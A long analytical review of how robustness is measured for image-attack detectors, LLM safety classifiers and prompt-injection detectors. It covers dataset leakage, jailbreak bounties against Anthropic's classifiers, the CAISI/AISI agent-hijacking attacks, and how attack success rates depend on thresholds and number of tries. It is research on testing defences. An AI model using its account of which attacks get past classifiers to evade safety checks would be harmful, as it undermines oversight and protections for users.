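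The detector's errors on unattacked images make the second result less impressive. Lorenz and colleagues report an F1 score for each attack, which combines the share of attacked images that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If half of the test images were unattacked, the scores imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 6% of unattacked images when built for AutoAttack and about 58% when built for the Carlini-Wagner attack. The Carlini-Wagner detector caught only 59% of attacked images, so it was close to guessing.

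The AutoAttack result comes from a static test of the detector. Lorenz and colleagues describe no attack that tries to fool the network and the detector together, so the 0.33% is the success rate of an attacker who doesn't know about the detector or ignores it. Tramèr and colleagues used such a combined attack to weaken the defence that has a separate detector for each class.

The network had no adversarial training either. A tiny change is usually enough to fool such a network, so an attack that looks for the smallest change can be hard to detect, while AutoAttack may change the image much more than it needs to. The models on RobustBench resist small changes, so an attack on them would often have to make larger ones, which might be easier to detect whichever attack made them. Lorenz and colleagues repeated some of the tests with smaller limits on the change and report that other attacks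 still outperformed AutoAttack, but these networks also had no robust training.

Their evidence on image size is similar. For ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, 11% of AutoAttack's images fooled the network and escaped a detector that saw only the image, compared with 4.33% at 64 by 64 pixels. The Carlini-Wagner attack's rate hardly changed, from 48.33% to 46%. AutoAttack's changes seem easier to detect in larger images, so its success rate on small ones is a poor guide to how it would do against a system with such a detector.

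None of this shows that RobustBench ranks its models in the wrong order. Lorenz and colleagues compared attacks on a single network design. Testing the ranking would require comparing several robust models, with and without a detector or at several image sizes. Lorenz and colleagues object mainly to the threat model, and Croce and colleagues partly agree, since they describe resistance to small pixel changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

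## Safety classifiers tested on prompts from unseen sources

Researchers usually build test sets for safety classifiers by combining existing datasets. Suppose a developer takes 1,000 harmful requests from a list of blunt one-line commands and 1,000 harmless texts from an archive of office email. She trains a classifier on 80% of the mixture and tests it on the rest. The classifier could score close to 100% by flagging short commands and passing anything with a subject line, although neither length nor format makes a text harmful. It would then pass a harmful request hidden in an email and flag a blunt request for a recipe.

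The test prompts were not in the classifier's training data, but the training and test prompts come from the same two sources, and anything that reveals a prompt's source also reveals its correct label.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found this problem in probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of the text. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset. The probes were over 98% accurate on other prompts from the same two datasets but caught only 0 to 43% of the prompts in two unseen harmful datasets. A simple program that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets.

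The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless, while keeping the grammar and length. The probes still flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o also rephrased them in a different style, the probes classified 83 to 100% as harmless, so the probes had been responding largely to the format. Language models that were asked whether a prompt was harmful got at least 96% right on both familiar and unseen datasets.

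### Training on every dataset but one

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the effect on a much larger collection of 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), prompt injections and attempts to extract a password. The harmless prompts include emails and ordinary questions. Fomin's main classifier is a probe that computes a weighted sum of activations from the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

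He tested it in two ways. In ordinary cross-validation, he split all the prompts at random into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, he trained on every dataset but one, tested on the missing one, and repeated this for each dataset. (He merged two similar password datasets, so there were 17 rounds.)

The results are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), the same measure as the AUROC reported earlier for the image detectors. Here, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

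| Language model behind the probe | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, unseen datasets | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama, the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Part of this rise may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers, because some may give generally higher scores than others. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. But some datasets were hard even on their own. The AUC was only 0.655 on BIPIA, where injections are hidden in emails, tables and code.

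The failures were also hard to predict. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of injections in the output of software tools, while the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none.

### How much the source gives away

Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, and they supply 61% of the prompts. We can work out how well a classifier would do if it knew only which dataset each prompt came from. If dataset $d$ supplies a share $w_d$ of all prompts, and a share $h_d$ of its prompts are harmful, the best such classifier gives every prompt in a dataset the more common answer:

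$$\text{accuracy from source alone}=\sum_d w_d\,\max(h_d,\,1-h_d).$$

For Fomin's datasets this is about 90%. Using $h_d$ as each prompt's score gives an AUC of about 0.97. The cross-validation AUC of 0.996 is therefore much less impressive than it looks, since a classifier that has learned nothing about attacks can get most of the way there from 0.5.

It is also easy to tell which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a separate classifier to do this, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It used sparse features, which re-express the activations as a long list of numbers that are mostly zero. With the raw activations, which the main probe used, accuracy was 89.1%.

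None of this proves that the probes relied on the source, and Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts caused the fall. Of the 50 features with the most weight in a version of the classifier built on sparse features, he identified 14 whose weight depended heavily on a particular dataset being in the training mix. Removing all 14 changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points. Accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both harmful and harmless prompts, so single-class datasets can't be the whole explanation. (A mixed dataset may still combine harmful prompts from one place with harmless ones from another.)

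Fomin tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma:

| Remedy | Change in accuracy on unseen datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Penalise the classifier for using information that reveals the dataset | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from small datasets more weight (two versions) | −1.0 and −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
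| Balance harmful and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set dataset-dependent sparse features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None came close to closing the gap. Deleting the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset of injected emails but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Deleting random directions instead made almost no difference. Some of the information that identifies a dataset also seems to help identify an attack, so a developer can't simply remove it.

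Fomin works for Zenity, a security company that stands to profit if people doubt existing detectors. But his main result is that his own classifiers scored poorly, and he has published the code.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing can be too easy if a similar dataset stays in training. Fomin's probe caught 71.1% of direct harmful requests when he left one of the two datasets containing them out of training, but 44.6% when he left out both. The unseen data must also play no part in designing features, selecting models or tuning thresholds. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) keeps three test sets out of all these steps, as well as training.

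Some vendors now run the test routinely. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) say they run it on every release of their own detector, which they evaluate on 16 public benchmarks. They report that the detector scored far below its average on one benchmark, made up of role-playing prompts, when they left that benchmark out of training.

### Public prompts and new prompts

Buyers of a finished classifier usually can't retrain it with one dataset left out, but they can test it on new prompts they write themselves. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available safety classifiers on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. Many of the new prompts present a harmful request as research or company business. The best classifier overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on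 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

The classifiers rank very differently on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B falls from first place to fifth, and LlamaGuard-3-1B rises from sixth to first. Young gives both scores for nine of the ten classifiers. Only 19 of the 36 possible pairs among those nine keep their order, and we would expect 18 to do so by chance.

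Young concludes that buyers should judge classifiers mainly by how well they generalise, and suggests that the public prompts may have leaked into the training data. But the share of harmful prompts also differs, at about 62% of the public prompts and 93% of the new ones by the paper's totals. A classifier that never flagged anything would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a fall of 32 points with no change in its behaviour. One that flagged everything would score 93% on the new prompts and beat all nine classifiers.

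To remove this effect, we need the scores on harmful prompts alone. Young does not report them separately for public and new prompts, but his other figures narrow them down to a range, because only ten of the new prompts are harmless. (His list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445. The other totals fit if he left out 100 harmless public prompts, and the ranges below assume that he did.)

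| Classifier | All public prompts correct | All new prompts correct | Harmful public prompts flagged | Harmful new prompts flagged | All harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% | 91% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% | 88% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% | 64% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% | 66% |
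| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% | 97% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's overall score fell by 26 points, but it flagged about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so the change in the mix of prompts explains the fall. Qwen3Guard-8B's score fell because it was worse at detecting the new harmful prompts. The share it flagged was 54 to 62 percentage points lower than in the old set.

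The two classifiers with the smallest gaps got more than a third of the harmless prompts wrong, but this hardly affects a score that includes only ten harmless prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 11.1% of its responses. Random guessing would produce no gap, so a small gap is a poor reason to choose a classifier.

The new ranking is also uncertain because the sample is small. Young puts the margin of error at about 8 points for 145 prompts, and only six prompts separate first place from third. He reports McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers on the same prompts, for overall accuracy but not for the new prompts alone.

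### Did the public prompts leak?

Young accepts that he can't prove leakage, and his results by category suggest that leakage isn't the full explanation. Across all the classifiers, error rates were 9 to 28% on JailbreakBench, a well-known public benchmark, depending on the category, but about 55% on public collections of jailbreaks. If exposure in training were enough to produce low error rates, the classifiers should have done well on those collections too, unless only JailbreakBench had leaked.

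The new prompts may simply be harder. The classifiers got 97% of the business-framed ones wrong, and Young wrote the new prompts himself, in styles he expected to succeed. Some of the labels are also debatable. His examples of attacks include a bereaved customer's plea for a late refund. He labelled almost all of his "boundary cases" harmful, and they include a question about which household chemicals should not be mixed. Young reports very high agreement between annotators, but a classifier may pass such prompts because its developer defined harmful prompts differently.

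To separate these explanations, a tester would need to change one thing at a time:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a gap would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Public prompts and new ones written by the same procedure | Style, difficulty, labelling rules and mix | The classifier had seen the public prompts |
| New prompts in the public style and the same requests in another style | The request and its label | The classifier depends on style |
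| Classifiers trained before and after the public set appeared | The prompts | Later classifiers had trained on them |

She should also report harmful and harmless prompts separately, and have independent people label both sets under each classifier's own policy. In a related check, *PIDS-Bench* (2026) runs other developers' detectors on its test set to see whether failures come from the test prompts or from how its own detectors were trained.

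Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested leakage more directly by searching the published training data of PIGuard, a prompt-injection detector. The data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, but only as short standalone prompts. Liu then placed all 62 in the output of simulated shopping tools. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the cases whose instructions were in its training data and 55.8% of the rest. Training on an attack's wording did not improve detection when the attack appeared in a different form, though the comparison is rough because only nine instructions were absent from the training data.

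PIGuard had also trained on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, and it did extremely well on BIPIA even though Liu tested it with attacks from the test half. Leakage of whole inputs could therefore still explain part of Qwen3Guard-8B's fall.

Many comparisons still use only public prompts. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, made in partnership with NVIDIA, scores classifiers on three open datasets from 2023 and 2024. The same institute produced one of the datasets and one of the classifiers.

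### Other results from 2026

Liu's main results support the view that scores depend heavily on the source. He ran fifteen detectors on BIPIA, on AgentDojo and on τ-bench, another set of simulated jobs for AI agents. For each test he set the threshold so that a detector flagged 1% of the harmless texts. These are the shares of attacks that three of them caught:

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
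|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

The detectors' ranking on BIPIA was almost unrelated to their ranking on AgentDojo (the rank correlation was 0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The image classifiers, by contrast, mostly kept their order on new photographs. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, had been trained on agent-style inputs, but Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the benchmarks. False alarms were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks.

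An operator may not notice when a detector stops working. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for three detectors on one public dataset and kept them fixed while changing the kind of input. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. On average, the detectors assigned missed attacks a 1% or lower probability of being attacks, so reviewing only inputs with uncertain scores would not have found most of them.

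Two studies report much better results on narrower tasks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents a detector for attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. In each test, its developers left one of four attack families out of training, and the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false alarms. But they drew the harmless prompts for both training and testing at random from a single pool, so a detector that had only learned to recognize that pool would also do well.

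*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports an AUC of at least 0.9996 for a detector of trigger-based prompt injections on unseen collections of documents. This is good evidence that a detector for one specific attack can work on documents from new sources. However, the result applies to texts cut to 100 words, and the developers found that the detection threshold has to account for text length.

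Developers can also prepare for a change they know is coming. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A simple probe missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks placed within very long code, because it averaged its score over the whole text. A new design that looks for the most suspicious short passage missed only 3% of the attacks in long code, even though it was not trained on any long texts. Fomin's problem was harder because the remedies had to work for any unseen dataset.

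### New sources without a responding attacker

None of these studies uses prompts adapted to the classifier under test. Some of the datasets come from live contests between attackers and defences, but those attackers were targeting other systems, so their prompts are transfer attacks here. A good score on an unseen source therefore shows that the classifier can handle a change of style or topic, but not that it is robust to adaptive attacks, which defeated most of the published text defences described earlier.

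An attacker can choose the source of the prompts, just as he can choose the kind of change to an image. Fomin's Llama probe was 81.8% accurate on average across unseen datasets but caught only 42.8% of the requests in one of them, HarmBench.

Kramár and colleagues' probe was much more robust to changes in attack length than to rewriting. It missed 9% of short attacks and 3% of long ones, but 42% of short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Gemini rewrote them without feedback from the probe. The researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

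## Safety classifiers under open-ended attack by people

A person whose prompt gets blocked can think about why, change it and try again, whereas the prompts in a fixed test set stay the same. Some developers therefore run bounties, which pay people for the weaknesses they report, or public challenges, which anyone can enter. The attackers choose their own inputs and have a reason to keep going. They usually see only the system's responses, so they know less than the researchers who retested the image defences, but their attacks are still adaptive.

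Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested one family of safety classifiers both on a fixed test set and under open-ended attack by people. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one classifier that screens prompts and another that screens the model's answer as the model writes it. A language model generated their training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The researchers mainly wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field such as chemical weapons. They reason that an amateur trying to make such a weapon would need many answers and couldn't check them.

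### The fixed set

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of its work, reports a test on a fixed set of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its own safety training, and 4.4% of the time once the classifiers were added. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

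This was a harder test than many because the attacks used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, including some designed to get past classifiers. However, Sharma and colleagues set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many of their jailbreak prompts as possible within a limit on false alarms, so the 4.4% may be slightly too low. No technique in the set obtained answers to all ten harmful questions, so the set contained no universal jailbreak.

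### The bounty and the public demonstration

The bounty came first and tested an earlier prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the protected model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the bounty, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

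None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict for general use, and no bounty participant could get past a classifier that blocked everything. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the bounty prompts against an improved version that refused much less, and fewer succeeded than against the prototype. But the participants had written those prompts to beat the prototype, so the replay was a static test of the improved version.

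The public demonstration ran for a week in February 2025 and, like the fixed set, covered chemical weapons, though the classifiers may not have been identical. Over more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours, participants tried to get answers to eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

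Attackers took less than a week to produce the kind of jailbreak missing from the fixed set. If the demonstration had closed after five days, it would not have turned one up either. The 4.4% may still be an accurate success rate for the prompts in that set, but it can't show whether a persistent attacker will eventually find a method that works on every question.

Anthropic's count of 339 participants includes only people who got past the first question, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The success rate of 4 in 339, or 1.2%, therefore leaves out everyone who failed that question.

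### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports bounties on four versions of the system. It counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that get the model to answer at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Version | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
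|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages: a cheap classifier, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal activations | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version increases compute by only about 1%. Its lower false-positive rate makes this result much more relevant to real use than the result of the 2025 bounty.

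The counts are too small to rank the last three versions. If the final version were exactly as weak as the two-stage one, we would expect 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and participants would find one or none about 48% of the time. Even if it were as weak as the previous generation, they would do so about 12% of the time. (These figures assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate.)

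The rules also changed between the second bounty and the third. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top prize to $35,000, and paid more for universal methods and less for narrower ones. It also stopped charging queries against participants' credits. When queries are free, people may send more half-hearted ones, which would lower the number of vulnerabilities found per query even if the classifier were no better.

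The two-stage version provides the clearest evidence that a clean record depends on who is attacking. No one in its bounty found a method that answered all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. They recommend regular testing by people alongside synthetic tests, because developers who rely on synthetic tests alone can overfit their classifiers to a limited set of cases.

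### A government test

All of these results come from the company that built the classifiers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found a similar gap when it tested how well a model resists prompt injection. It ran the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without a separate safety classifier, on the simulated jobs in AgentDojo. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the best of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 11% of the time.

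CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model. They designed the attacks using some tasks in one simulated workplace and tested them on others, so the attacks could not be fitted to the test cases. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other settings without being redesigned for them.

CAISI separately measured the effect of persistence by repeating each attack 25 times on five malicious tasks, such as sending the user's files to a stranger. With the model and attacks unchanged, the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. An operator who had seen only the original 11% would have badly underestimated the risk from an attacker who can design new attacks or keep trying.

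### Hours, skill and prizes

Participants in the 2025 bounty found no universal jailbreaks in 4,720 hours. By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule, this result is compatible with one universal jailbreak for every 1,600 hours of work. Participants in the public demonstration found one in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, participants would find none in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time, so we can't conclude that the prototype was harder to break than the classifiers in the demonstration.

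That calculation treats every hour as equally useful, which favors the contests. Anthropic estimates that the four people who completed the demonstration each needed at least 33 hours and averaged 50. Together they spent only about 200 of the 3,700 hours. At most 112 of the 339 participants can have spent 33 hours on it, so at least two thirds gave up or ran out of time before reaching the fastest finisher's total. A contest could collect thousands of hours from casual visitors without anyone making a serious attempt.

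The hours are also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues estimated them from usage logs and adjusted them using participants' own reports, which they say may have made the total too high.

Prizes affect what people look for and when they stop. Participants in the demonstration moved on to the next question as soon as they passed one, as Anthropic points out, so they had little reason to seek more detailed answers. That may be why the successful answers to seven of the eight questions had less detail on average than an unprotected model's, though it could also mean that jailbreaks make the model less useful to an attacker.

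Simon Willison, a software developer, criticised the 2025 bounty for setting a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He argued that a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks makes sense for a weapon that takes dozens of answers to build. But if one answer is enough to cause harm, the nine reports with answers to more than six questions all count as failures. Anthropic accepts that it offers less protection against threats that need only a little help from the model.

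A contest can also be easier or harder than a real attack. In the demonstration, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses. But real attackers have no deadline, and those with the most to gain may not enter contests.

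The system in the contest may also differ from the one in use. Anthropic warned in May 2025 that its production classifiers might be less robust than those in the demonstration, because they were smaller and were meant to raise fewer false alarms.

These differences make it hard to compare contests run by different developers, as does the lack of a common definition of a serious success. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that there was no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, and proposed a five-level scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The level depends on how much the attacker gains, how many tasks the method works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Without a shared scale, four successes reported by one developer could be less serious than a single success reported by another.

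### Reporting by number of attempts

Some developers now report how an attacker's success rate rises with the number of attempts. According to figures VentureBeat reports from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, an automated attacker that learned from its failures succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

In a different test, where the same model operated a computer, the attacker had no success even after 200 attempts.

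VentureBeat contrasts this approach with OpenAI's single-attempt figures for o1, an older model. One of these is a 5% success rate for getting o1 to write malicious code. That rate isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 4.7%, because the attacks and the definitions of success were different. Both figures also describe whole models rather than safety classifiers alone.

By late 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The six-week delay in that title is a separate decision about the training of a later model. A single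 successful jailbreak can do more harm with a more capable model, so a classifier that was good enough for one model may be inadequate for the next, even if attackers' measured success rate has not changed.

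## What must match before two attack success rates are compared

Anthropic's 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 5% for o1, even though the numbers are almost the same. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) work out when such a comparison is sound.

They start from medical trials. If 65% of the patients in a trial survive for three years on a new drug, doctors care about the figure because it estimates the survival rate among future patients. Statisticians call that wider quantity the estimand. An attack success rate has an estimand too, and three things fix it:

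- the success criteria, which define what output counts as harmful
- the distribution of goals, meaning the range of things attackers ask for and how often they ask for each
- the attacker's conditions, such as what he knows about the system, which methods he may use and how many tries he gets

Two attack success rates can be compared only if the quantities they estimate, their estimands, are comparable. Suppose a researcher compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The new drug will probably look better even if it does nothing, because fewer patients die in two years than in three. By enrolling more patients, the researcher would only measure the misleading difference more precisely.

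The test must also measure its estimand accurately, and the choice of goals can prevent this. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a large comparison of jailbreaks that included ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. The comparison had reported success rates above 80% in this category for two GPT models. But in the researchers' view, answering would clearly break the rules for only one of the ten requests. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed, so much of the "success" may have been the models answering acceptable questions. (The judge, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded, can also make mistakes, and may make more of them for one system than for another.)

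### Clean accuracy and the denominator

Even with identical attacks, two common measures can put classifiers in opposite orders:

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate, among inputs first classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 95% | 57% | 40% |
| Classifier B | 80% | 52% | 35% |

A has the higher robust accuracy, but B has the lower attack success rate. There is no contradiction, because

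$$\text{robust accuracy}=\text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate}).$$

B loses a smaller share of its correct answers, but it started with fewer. Its test is also easier, because its attack success rate excludes the 20% of inputs it gets wrong without any attack, and those probably include many that would have been easy to attack. A tester can remove this advantage by counting only the inputs that both classifiers get right without an attack, although the result then describes only those inputs.

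An operator choosing between the two should normally pick A, which gives more right answers both with and without an attacker. The attack success rate is more useful to a researcher who wants to know how often attacks turn right answers into wrong ones. But it can't be used alone, because a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" would have a perfect attack success rate of 0% and would be certified on every input.

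Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) met the same problem in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* when they tested 204 ImageNet classifiers, mainly to see how well they classified new photographs. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on changed data, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both sets, but they would call the first more robust, because the second's lead on the changed data comes from its higher starting accuracy.

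To separate the two effects, they define the effective robustness of a classifier $f$ as

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the changed data, and $\beta$ gives the accuracy on the changed data that we would expect from an ordinary classifier with the same standard accuracy. Li and colleagues' distance from the line, described earlier, applies the same idea to robust accuracy.

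A positive $\rho$ doesn't mean a training method is worth using. Taori and colleagues tested classifiers on short runs of similar video frames, scoring each classifier on the frame it handled worst. Adversarially trained networks did 6.7 percentage points better on average than their standard accuracy predicted. But adversarial training had lowered standard accuracy so much that adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks scored 8.5 points lower on this test than ResNet-50 networks trained without it. Taori and colleagues therefore also ask whether accuracy on the changed data rises in absolute terms. For attacks, the simplest precaution is to publish clean and robust accuracy together, since anyone can calculate the attack success rate from them.

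### False alarms

A safety classifier that blocks everything is like a classifier that answers "cat" every time. Its attack success rate is zero, but it is useless. Most real filters give each text a suspicion score and block the text if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold brings a filter closer to blocking everything, so it stops more attacks but also more harmless texts.

Suppose that harmless texts score 0 on average on two filters, with a standard deviation of 1. Attacks score 2 on average on filter C and 2.5 on filter D, with the same spread. If all the scores follow normal distributions, these are the shares of attacks that get through:

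| Harmless texts blocked | Attacks that get past C | Attacks that get past D |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 43% |
| 10% | 24% | 11% |

D is better in both rows. But if C's developer tests at the 10% setting and D's developer tests at the 1% setting, the published success rates will be 24% for C and 43% for D, and buyers will choose C, the worse filter.

A fair test sets both classifiers' thresholds to block the same share of harmless texts before the attacks begin, as Liu did at 1% for his fifteen detectors. The harmless texts must also be the same, because a filter that rarely blocks office email may often block questions about medicine. If the tester can't change a vendor's threshold, she should at least report the share of harmless texts blocked alongside the attack success rate. For example, the result of Anthropic's 2025 bounty means little without the prototype's 44% refusal rate.

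### How many tries

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of mismatched estimands is a paper that compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, a 2023 language model. That paper reported success rates of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a request.

For their own method, they collected eight responses under each of 49 combinations of the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. That gave 392 responses per request, and a scoring model picked the one most likely to count as a success. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of search and then collected a single response. The 0.89 is roughly the chance that at least one of 392 responses is harmful, while the 0.31 is the chance that one particular response is.

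By the same calculation as for 300 tries earlier, 392 independent tries with a 1% chance each succeed at least once about 98% of the time. The new method might still be better than GCG, but we can't tell that from these two figures. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, in which GCG also counts as successful if any of 392 of the strings from its 500 steps works.

The term "attack success rate" makes such mismatches easy to miss. It usually means the share of *goals* that the attacker achieves in at least one attempt, though it sounds like the share of attempts that succeed. If he makes 50 attempts at each of 100 goals and achieves 83 of the goals, his success rate is 83%, even if only 83 of the 5,000 attempts worked.

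Goals also differ in difficulty. If each try at goal $g$ succeeds with probability $p_g$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent tries is $1-(1-p_g)^K$, and the estimand is the average of this over all goals. Changing $K$ can reverse the order of two filters on this average. For example, a "patchy" filter might always miss 20% of goals and always stop the rest, while a "leaky" one misses each goal on 5% of tries.

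| Tries per goal | Goals achieved against the patchy filter | Goals achieved against the leaky filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 10 | 20% | 40% |
| 50 | 20% | 92% |

The leaky filter is four times better against an attacker who tries once and far worse against one who keeps trying. The top row alone is not enough to predict the bottom row. For Claude Opus 4.5, the reported success rate was 4.7% with one attempt. If every goal had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the rate would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The reported rates were lower, at 33.6% and 63.0%, even though the attacker learned from its failures, so some goals were probably much harder than others.

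Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect in their own experiments on two Llama 2 models, taking 49 responses per request under each setting. The chance that a single response was harmful stayed near 20% under nearly all settings, but the chance that at least one of the 49 was harmful rose as they made the model's choice of words more random. The extra randomness lowered the chance per response for many requests. For others, it raised that chance from practically zero to a small value, so that 49 responses could include a harmful one. The earlier paper had concluded that some settings make models more vulnerable, but most of the increase came from counting the best of many responses.

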